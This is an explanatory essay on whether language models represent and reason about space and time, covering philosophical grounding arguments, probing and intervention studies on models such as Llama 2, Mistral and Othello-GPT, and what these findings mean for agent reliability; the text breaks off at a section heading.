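# Whether language models understand space and time, and what the gaps mean for agent reliability

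## What understanding space and time would mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, and companies now use the same models for jobs that depend on place and time, such as booking travel, keeping a shop in stock and steering a robot around a kitchen. People disagree about whether such a model understands space and time. Critics hold that a system made from text has no connection to where things are or when they happen. Others answer that text contains a good deal of information about how the world is laid out, or that the people who wrote the text provide the connection. The dispute began in philosophy and linguistics, years before companies used models for these jobs, and parts of it have little bearing on whether a model books a flight for the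 right day.

### From text to action

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how training compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. After enough of these adjustments, tokens that appear in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together. To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

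A model's training data end at a date called the training cutoff, and later events have not shaped its parameters. Newer facts can reach the model only through its context window, the text that it can take into account at one time. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that help to manufacture rockets, puts the windows of current models at 128,000 to more than a million tokens. In the standard design, the computation needed to relate the parts of a text to one another grows with the square of its length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as much. The model may also fail to use a fact inside the window. *RocketSmith* cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that accuracy on retrieval tasks drops when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long text, and a date mentioned once, early in a long job, tends to end up there.

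On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal, and the software that lets it do this is called the harness. When the model writes a request in an agreed format (a tool call), the harness runs the requested program, such as a web search, a clock or a booking system, and adds the result to the context window. An agent's information therefore comes from its training or its context window. If the harness leaves something out of the window, the agent has to fetch it, infer it or do without it.

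### Order is not duration

Tokens arrive in sequence, and the network has information about their positions, but not about how much time passed between them. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe, reads the first step and types "What next?" one second later. If the user had typed the same words a week later, the token sequence would be identical unless the software added a timestamp, and the network would compute identical probabilities from it. A better network could not distinguish the two cases either, because its input would be the same. No computation runs between the model's reply and the user's next message.

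A language model can't reliably measure elapsed time by counting its own tokens. The count measures how much text has gone by, but elapsed time also depends on the hardware, the server load and how long its tools take to run. For example, a program that ran for three seconds and one that ran for three hours can return the same line of text.

Ordinary language does record the order of events. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to research on how sentence patterns mirror what they describe: stories tend to mention events in the order they happened ("Veni, vidi, vici"), and speakers tend to mention near things before far ones ("here and there"). A network that learns these patterns learns something real about before and after, but not necessarily about duration. Caesar's phrase, for example, doesn't indicate how long the war took.

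### The case that text cannot supply grounding

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for. The psychologist Stevan Harnad set out the classic worry about it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which concerned a different kind of machine from a language model. He asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, when their meaning seemed to come from the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers manage with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world. A learner with no first language would go endlessly from one meaningless string to the next. Harnad proposed that elementary names such as "horse" would be grounded in internal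 copies of sensory input and in learned detectors for the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys.

The argument does not apply directly to language models. Harnad was describing systems that apply explicit rules to symbols according to their shape, and he placed neural networks outside that class. He proposed them as the part of a system that could learn the detectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that networks seem to have a similar problem, because their vectors relate only to other vectors. They also doubt Harnad's solution, because connecting a word to an image connects one representation to another and does not explain how the image comes to be about a horse.

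In *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper about language models, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a link between linguistic form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". Their best-known example is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers, learns the statistical patterns of their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but Bender and Koller expect it to fail when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never had anything to do with coconuts. In another example, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then has to execute a program. They think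 more text would not help, since people keep saying new things about a world that keeps changing.

The catapult prediction has held up poorly. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models already often gave plausible replies to such questions. Bender and Koller acknowledge a gap in the Java example, since real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. They call this partial grounding and say that a learner would need some built-in way to recognise it. But if unit tests count as grounding, it is hard to see why dated news reports, timetables and lists of coordinates should not. The strict form of the argument also covers only systems that learn from form alone, while many current models also learn from images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller allow that models could conceivably learn meaning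 from such data, to the extent that the data contain it.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in November 2025 to found the company AMI, makes a claim about engineering, whereas Bender and Koller's is about principle. He grants that language models write good code. He told Wired that this is useful but "it’s not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", a remark repeated in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He gave his reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to a Korea Herald report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026). He said that predicting the next word works in programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but most of what happens in the physical world is far less predictable. Any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, he said,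 while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. He proposes a world model, an internal representation of how things are arranged and how they change, which a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the company World Labs, has made a similar argument for what she calls spatial intelligence.

LeCun's comparison proves less than it seems to. A teenager has spent about sixteen years seeing and moving around before the first driving lesson, so the hours at the wheel undercount the training. LeCun could fairly reply that a text-trained model lacks exactly those years. Self-driving cars steer using cameras and other sensors, so their shortcomings are weak evidence about what can or cannot be learned from text. LeCun is also discussing human-level intelligence, which is a much higher standard than getting to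 the right warehouse on the right day.

### The replies

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that reference determines meaning. For example, people who know what a postage stamp is would still recognise one that was made of glass, larger than a house, or only online, even if they had never considered such a case. It would be a stamp because of its role, which is that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter arrives. On this theory, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, called its conceptual role. Text can reveal these roles because people use their concepts to produce it, much as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the motion of the moon.

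Words for space and time seem to suit this theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that "left" is defined relative to "right" and "east" relative to "west", and Tuesday is likewise the day between Monday and Wednesday. But these words also raise a problem for the theory, because the relations among "east", "west", "sunrise" and the names of cities fit the Earth and a mirror image of the Earth equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, so something other than coherence has to pick out the one that fits this world. For example, the role of "today" is to pick out the day on which someone uses it, and a model could have that role exactly right without having the date.

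Piantadosi and Hill concede part of this. They treat reference as an optional aspect of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others, and they accept that the octopus lacks some aspects of what "coconut" means, such as how a coconut looks. They also say that the models of 2022 could not simulate situations in which their own behaviour affects their surroundings. That may be a modest gap for a chatbot, but an agent arranging a delivery needs both reference and the ability to simulate the effects of its own actions.

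Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but argue that reference requires less than it seems to. If ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they have said nothing. But when Luke, a student who has just read that sentence in a short article, texts it to a friend, he says something false about Peano (Gödel proved it), though he has no experience of Peano and knows nothing else about him. Luke can refer to Peano because he belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name traces back to Peano himself. This is the externalist view of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. If it is right, the skeptics' description of the training data leaves out the history of the strings, which may connect a model's words to the world whether or not the model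 has any access to it.

The reply works only if a language model belongs to a speech community and can have at least a minimal, implicit intention to use a word as that community uses it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether either condition is met. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) questions the second, pointing out that Kripke himself required anyone borrowing a name from earlier speakers to intend to defer to them.

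Reference this easy guarantees very little in practice. On this account, a model that wrongly places Lyon north of Paris still refers to Lyon. Mandelkern and Linzen close with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learned language through a text screen. Most people would agree that Izzy can talk about the outside world, but he would still need somebody to type in the date for him to know it.

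Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that people call grounding. A representation may be linked to the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what two speakers have established between them, or to a store of facts. They argue that only the first connects a representation to something other than another representation. That link needs a causal chain from the thing to the representation, and a history of learning or selection that sets a standard for representing the thing correctly. Text can supply the causal chain through testimony, which is how most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that reinforcement learning from human feedback can supply the standard. People rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and the rankings shape further training, so a false answer counts as a failure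 by a measure outside language.

It follows that a model does not need a camera or a body to understand space and time, and that having one is not enough. CLIP learns to match pictures to captions, but no step in its training sets a standard of truth. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions down into steps for a robot, but the robot's success or failure is never used to train the model. Internal structure that matches the world is not enough by itself either. Coelho Mollo and Millière review early evidence that models encode the coordinates of cities and the shape of colour space, but they do not base their case on it, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between two sets of things.

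It is unclear how much human feedback can contribute to grounding. Raters reward what they believe is true, so their rankings look like another link in the chain of testimony. Their standard is also fixed at training time, so an answer that names a country's president can earn a high rating and be false a year later, with no change in the model. Grounding, on this account, does not require accuracy either. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals often misrepresent the presence of a predator, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator. They do not claim that grounded models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reasonably asks what grounding then achieves.

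Researchers disagree about whether language models can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book that reviews the debate, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers who answered agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that the question is ultimately empirical and should be settled by studying the models' internal representations. This seems the most promising approach for space and time, provided that researchers first specify which question they are asking.

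### Three questions in one word

Words borrowed from human psychology can decide a matter before any experiment does. IBM (2026) described the work of Adrian de Wynter, a Microsoft researcher who had peer-reviewed hundreds of computer science papers over two years. He found that 57% of them started from the assumption that language models have human-like traits, and that when a paper set out to study those traits, 77% concluded that they exist. To make his point he wired logic gates out of goats in the computer game *Age of Empires II* and described the herd as "agentic". "Understand" invites the same trouble, and with space and time it covers at least three questions:

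- **Reasoning:** can the model reason correctly about places and times that someone describes to it?
- **Representation:** do its outputs depend on an internal representation of those places and times?
- **Own situation:** does it have correct information about its own place and time?

The last is a part of what researchers call situational awareness, which also includes whether a model can tell a test from real use.

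A language model can reason correctly about the times it is given and still be unable to tell what time it is now. Suppose a user writes that her flight leaves at 18:00, that she wants to be at the airport two hours early, and that the drive takes 90 minutes. A competent model answers that she should set off at 14:30. If she comes back later and asks, "Should I leave now?", the model has no basis for an answer unless there is a timestamp in its context window or a clock it can call. Conversely, a model whose harness stamps every message with the time can repeat the time correctly but make a mistake in a subtraction that crosses midnight.

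The first failure is dangerous because the model may answer anyway. Shipton's *AI makes mistakes because of its lack of human knowledge, says report* summarises a 2026 paper by the sociologist Harry Collins, the computer scientist Simon Thorne and two colleagues, who use the term "response imperative" for models' tendency to reply whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so. Collins and Thorne trace it to the lack of a human upbringing, in which people learn when to admit that they are unsure. Whether or not they are right about the cause, a user at the door with a suitcase has the same problem.

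It is harder to find out whether an answer depends on an internal representation, because a model can give the same correct answer without one. A forum thread from the GPT-4 period, *What evidence is there of LLM's containing world models?*, gives the example of "What country is south of Chad?" A model could answer from a memorised sentence, or it could convert Chad to coordinates, move south and convert back to a country. Another participant asked ChatGPT which countries lie under the most direct flight from Ecuador to Sri Lanka. It got most of the individual questions right and correctly said that the plane would miss Egypt. But it described a route mostly south of the equator, across southern Africa, whereas the shortest path runs almost wholly north of the equator, over the Sahel. One conversation with an old model proves little about models in general, but it does show that a model can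 answer a series of geographical questions correctly and still get the overall route wrong.

Changing the layout is a better test, because memorised sentences then don't help. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who drew small grid worlds in text characters and showed models what "left" or "north" meant in a few of them. GPT-3, the largest model they tried, could apply the words to new grids, even rotated ones. Other researchers look inside the network for something like a map. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has objected that finding one does not prove that the outputs depend on it. Good predictions can also come from a map that is badly wrong. To show that the outputs depend on the map, an experimenter has to alter it and see whether the answers change accordingly.

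### Reliability

An agent is reliable if it does the intended thing repeatedly under changing conditions. Most tests report average task success, which can be the same for agents that differ in reliability. For example, two agents could each score 90% across ten kinds of task, with the first succeeding nine times out of ten at every kind and the second always succeeding at nine kinds and always failing at the tenth. If each agent does a single task eight times and its runs are independent, the first has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of getting all eight right, whichever task it is. The second gets all eight right on nine of the ten tasks, and its owner can learn not to use it for the other one.

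A test score doesn't show how an agent will perform when conditions change. An agent may schedule deliveries correctly for months because the messages it reads include the date. If an update to the harness then drops the dates from the context window, the agent starts relying on a date inferred from its training data. The model's parameters have not changed, and its earlier score was accurate for the conditions under which it was tested.

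In practice, the three questions need separate answers because the failures have different repairs. If the model lacks the date, the harness can supply it in one line of text. That line won't help a model that miscounts days across the end of a month, although a calendar program might. If the model's correct answers came from memorised sentences rather than from a map, neither repair fixes the cause, which may stay hidden until the agent meets a street or a warehouse that its training data never described.

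## Places and dates recovered from the activations of Llama 2

Most of the argument over maps inside language models goes back to a single study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. Gurnee and Tegmark examined Llama 2, a family of models whose parameters Meta had put online in July 2023. They asked whether training on text had left these models with a huge collection of separate correlations or with something more coherent, and tested this by trying to extract a map of the world from the models. Llama 2 is now several generations old, but researchers still use the method and still argue about what it proves.

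### How the probe works

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names. Three listed places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three covered historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. Each entry was paired with its true latitude and longitude or its date. They dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, to exclude those that were probably missing from a model's training data.

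They ran each name through the model and saved each layer's activation at the name's last token. A language model processes text from left to right, so this is the first token whose activations can depend on the whole name.

A probe is a small separate model that an experimenter trains to predict a fact from activations. Here it was a linear regression, which predicts the latitude of a place as a weighted sum of the numbers in its activation, using the same weights for every place. An activation in Llama 2 contains between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model. If A is the table of activations, with one row per name, and Y is the table of true answers, then ridge regression chooses the weights W that minimise

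‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to memorise the answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best weights have an exact formula, in which I is the identity matrix:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The language model itself doesn't change at any point. Gurnee and Tegmark then scored the probe on names that they had kept out of the fitting, using R²:

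R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average position every time.

### What it recovered

R² rose steadily until about the middle layers, then levelled off. Larger models did better on every list. Pythia, another family of models, did much worse than Llama 2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because it had been trained on 300 billion tokens rather than 2 trillion. The table gives R² 60% of the way through the layers of the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

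| List | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

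The last column shows results for a probe that was itself a small neural network, with 256 hidden units. It can detect curved relationships that a weighted sum would miss, but it performed barely better than the linear probe. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least in a form that a linear probe can decode.

An R² of 0.91 can still leave large errors on a world map. If the longitudes on a list had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be about 21 degrees, or roughly 1,800 kilometres at the latitude of New York. The fit was worse within New York City, where an R² of 0.359 makes the typical error only about a fifth smaller than it would be if the probe put every school and church at the same average point. That is too imprecise for directing a courier across the city. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected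 the poor fit because most of the places on that list are obscure, and they noted that the largest model had its biggest relative advantage there.

Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference to the fit, but putting ten random tokens before the name made it noticeably worse. This is relevant to agents because they seldom encounter a place name in an otherwise empty context window.

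### Whose map is it?

A probe can supply geographic information that the model lacks. Suppose a network stores only which country a place is in, with a separate feature for each country. The probe is trained on true coordinates, so it could set its weights for the France feature to the coordinates of the middle of France. It would then place every French town there and score well, even though the network had no information about where France is.

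Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on whole countries that they had left out of the fitting. They measured proximity error, which is the share of names that the probe put closer to a place's true position than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error on world places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. In New York, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than guessing. Leaving out a whole century had far less effect on dates, raising the error on historical figures from 0.115 to 0.119.

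The probe tended to put a country left out of its training data in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own layout and that the probe memorises how to convert it into human coordinates. They concede that a hierarchy of regional features unrelated to national borders could produce the same pattern. In another test, they trained probes without any examples of one type of entity, such as lakes, then tested them on that type. The error on world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, which suggests that the model uses much the same directions for cities and natural landmarks. The exception was the list of songs, films and books, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

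A probe can recover some location information even from an untrained network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an R² of 0.988 for the coordinates of street intersections in a network trained on Manhattan. A network of the same design with random parameters gave 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. These figures don't carry over to Llama 2, which processes different inputs, but they show that an R² of 0.5 may not reflect anything a network learned about location.

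### Marcus's objection, and maps made from word counts

Gary Marcus had little doubt about this study's results, but he replied that a correlation with location is not a model of locations. He pointed out that the probe had put dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean on the published map. His co-author Ernie Davis proposed asking the language model how far one of those cities is from a city that the probe placed correctly. If the answer matches the wrong position, the model is using the map. Davis bet "very long odds" that it would not match. He also noticed that the map runs from −180 to 180 degrees of longitude without joining at the ends.

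The cities in the ocean are weaker evidence than they look, because the dots on the map are the probe's predictions, and regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of the data. For an American city on a worldwide list, that pull is eastwards, out to sea. The break in longitude comes from the labels the experimenters chose, and a linear probe trained on those labels could not join the two ends of the longitude scale, whatever the model contained. Davis's test avoids both problems because it concerns how the model uses its own representation.

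Marcus also said that the finding was not new, and he was largely right. In 2009 Louwerse and Zwaan had recovered the approximate relative positions of cities from how often words occur near each other. Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, lists later precedents, including map-like representations of German cities in 2018 and probes of GPT-2 in 2022, and concludes that the ability does not require a large model. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the early co-occurrence studies covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They also cite a 2012 paper that recovered the fictional geography of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

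Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why this happens. Let Pᵢ be how often word i occurs and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j occur close together. They assume that for words such as the months,

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(distance between i and j)

so that January and March occur together more or less often than chance according to how many months separate them, and the same goes for June and August. The table of these ratios then has a special form: each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Its main patterns of variation are always sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding programs, which learn only from such counts, store the strongest patterns first. The slowest pair of waves gives month m the coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which puts the twelve months on a circle. Years don't wrap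 round, so they form an open curve. For places, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can add several of them together to approximate latitude and longitude.

The predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of larger models. The circle remained even after Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together, because other seasonal words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears near December more often than near August.

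So recovering a map does not show that a model has gone beyond the statistics of its text. The model may still use the map even if it came only from those statistics. More probing can't settle whether it does.

### Changing the activation

Gurnee and Tegmark also began to change the representation and observe the effect on the output. They looked for single neurons in Llama 2 whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some whose activity tracked an entity's location or date. They called these space neurons and time neurons. These neurons came from training on next-token prediction alone, so the probe could not have created them.

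They then fixed one time neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model at a series of values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19…". Changing the neuron's value changed the predicted decade in all three cases. They also set space neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. With one of these neurons off, the model's loss on the word "Europe" rose by 1.97 in a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, the model gave the right word about a seventh of its former probability.

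This is causal evidence, but there isn't much of it. Three works and one neuron are a small sample, and the volcano example comes from a list of the ten worst-affected passages, with no average effect reported. The time neurons are also harder to interpret. When the experimenters turned one off, the model had the most trouble with album titles rather than dates, in passages about 1990s singles.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, addressed the criticism directly using two other models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. Intervening on the models' spatial representations affected both next-word prediction and a separate task that relied on geographical information. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophy paper, describes an experiment of this type in more detail. The researchers moved the activation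 for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from the value that the probe implied for its true coordinates. Moving it away made the model much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only slightly.

The lopsided result leaves room for doubt, because damaging an activation can spoil an answer for many reasons. The evidence would be more convincing if changing Tokyo's coordinates in the activations to Lima's made the model say that Tokyo is in Peru.

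### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found calendar structure without telling their software what to look for. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few recurring directions, and grouped the directions that pointed in similar ways. In some of the groups from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay on a circle in the right order, and in others the months did. These circles could not have come from an experimenter's labels, as they might with a probe.

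They then gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is", in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. If the days have numbers α from 0 to 6, the position of a day on an ideal circle is

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the plane in which the activations at the word "Monday" came closest to this circle. They then replaced Monday's position in that plane with another day's, such as Thursday's. They set the rest of that activation to its average over all the questions, so that it held no other trace of Monday, and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. If the model uses the circle to identify the day, it should now favour Saturday.

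Changing the circle changed the model's answer, and in the early layers it had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's score was on average 2.58 above the old one's, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of the new answer. With the circle that the autoencoder had found, the average gap was 2.01. The effect faded after about layer 15, by which point the model had copied the information about the day to the end of the sentence. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

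This is much better evidence than a good fit, because the model gives the particular wrong answer that the experiment predicts. It answers Marcus's general objection for days and months, but not for cities. The same paper also illustrates his point. GPT-2 has the circles too but apparently could not use them, since it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and random guessing would get 7.

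### Reading the circle is not adding on it

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Small networks trained only on this type of arithmetic use a more direct method, similar to rotating a position around the circle. For days of the week, each a seventh of a turn, this would mean finding the day two days after Monday by rotating Monday's position by two-sevenths of a turn.

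They showed this by moving activations between questions. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the months question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. (Sometimes it said 114, probably because the months question doesn't require keeping track of hundreds.) The addition happens at layer 18, but the circle for the answer doesn't become readable at the end of the question until layers 22 to 25, so the model can't be using that circle to add. At layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the addition. Turning them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

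Most of the model's errors on offsets of up to one full cycle came when the answer had to pass the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum in 63% of their interventions. Asked which month comes 20 months after October, for example, the model could add 10 and 20 to get 30 and then fail to convert 30 to June. A developer who saw only the wrong month might blame the model's knowledge of the calendar or its addition, although the addition was correct at least some of the time.

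The two results are compatible because Engels and colleagues changed the day that the model read from the question, and Feucht and colleagues followed what the model did next. But Feucht's group warns that its findings come from a single model and may not apply to others.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues thought the space between the days on the circle might represent the hours between them, because in Mistral 7B the activation for "very late on Monday" lay a little closer to Tuesday. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) seemed to strengthen the case in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the model's activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, its preferred answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved the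 activation in a straight line between the same two points, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) challenged this reading. Wurgaft and colleagues had changed the activation at layer 28, where so little of the network remains that a smooth change passes almost directly to the output. When Gupta and colleagues made the change at layer 2 instead, the output moved in steps, hardly changing near each day and then changing quickly between one day and the next.

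A separate test of hours used sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the model's representation of Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push off the circle of days, in a direction that separates "late" from "early", made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents and uses the time of day, but outside the circle of days. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the day's position around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about rain shifted it by a similar amount.

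Prompts that were uncertain about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. Given "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that activations from ordinary web text fall in the gaps. They acknowledge that days may be a special case because there are only seven, and that the names of the days account for part of the step pattern. Even so, researchers who draw a smooth curve through seven points are supplying part of that curve themselves.

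### Years, layouts and city streets in newer models

Most of this research uses fairly small models with open parameters, because outsiders can't read or change the activations of a model offered only through a commercial service. As a result, only the companies that run the largest systems can check whether those systems add months the way Llama 3.1 8B does.

The findings for years resemble those for days. *The Other Mind* (2025) probed ten models and found that the early layers represent years as numbers, while deeper layers arrange them around a reference year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) changed the activations themselves. In OLMo2-7B, a small set of directions controls the tense of the verb that follows a year, so swapping in the activation from another year can turn a past tense into a future one. But at the early layers, the swap worked more than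 90% of the time even when the activation came from a four-digit number that wasn't a year. A probe for dates could score very well on such a model while partly detecting numbers that look like dates.

Agents also have to deal with places that no training text mentioned, such as the shelves of a particular shop. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B sentences such as "the watch is to the right of the radio". Linear probes could tell above, below, left and right apart in almost every layer after the first few. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on artificial descriptions of layouts also worked on more natural ones in four languages. Pushing activations along the probe's directions raised or lowered the probability of the correct word, most strongly in the middle layers. Memorised geography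 can't explain these results, because the descriptions were new to the models.

Adding coordinates to the training text may not be enough to fix the weak map of New York. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on descriptions of locations in Los Angeles with the exact latitude and longitude written alongside. In GPT-OSS, a text-only model, the activations still did not form a coherent layout. They formed one when the training supplied each position as a continuous signal instead of as digits. A string of digits next to a street description does not appear with the thousands of other words, varying by season or region, that give months and famous cities their layout.

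## Models trained on board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits

Nobody can list everything that Llama 2 could have learned about the world from its training text, so it is hard to say how much of the world its internal map captures correctly. Several groups have avoided this problem by training models from scratch on a small world whose structure they know completely, such as a board game or the streets of Manhattan. They can then check whether a model has learned that structure or only how to continue sequences of moves or turns. Most of these models are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, but their tokens are moves, turns or positions instead of pieces of words.

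### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can change squares on the far side of the board. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 and D6, without the rules, the layout of the board or the colour of any disc.

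In new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on an untrained network. A small neural network used as a probe got only 1.7% wrong. It still got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so its accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned.

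To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missed and illegal moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the adjustment to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can reach and the model could not have seen in training, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. There is still no evidence of this kind for the cities in Llama 2.

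Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it sorts squares into empty, "mine" and "yours", where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move. The first linear probes had failed because they sorted discs into black and white. The player to move changes every turn, so a direction in the activations that stands for black on one turn stands for white on the next, and the two cancel out in a linear probe for black that covers all the turns. The model predicts both players' moves, and swapping all the colours on a board gives one player the moves that the other had, so with "mine" and "yours" the network doesn't have to learn the rules separately for each colour. Using the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change the owner of a disc in the model's representation of the board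 with simple vector arithmetic.

### Many small rules

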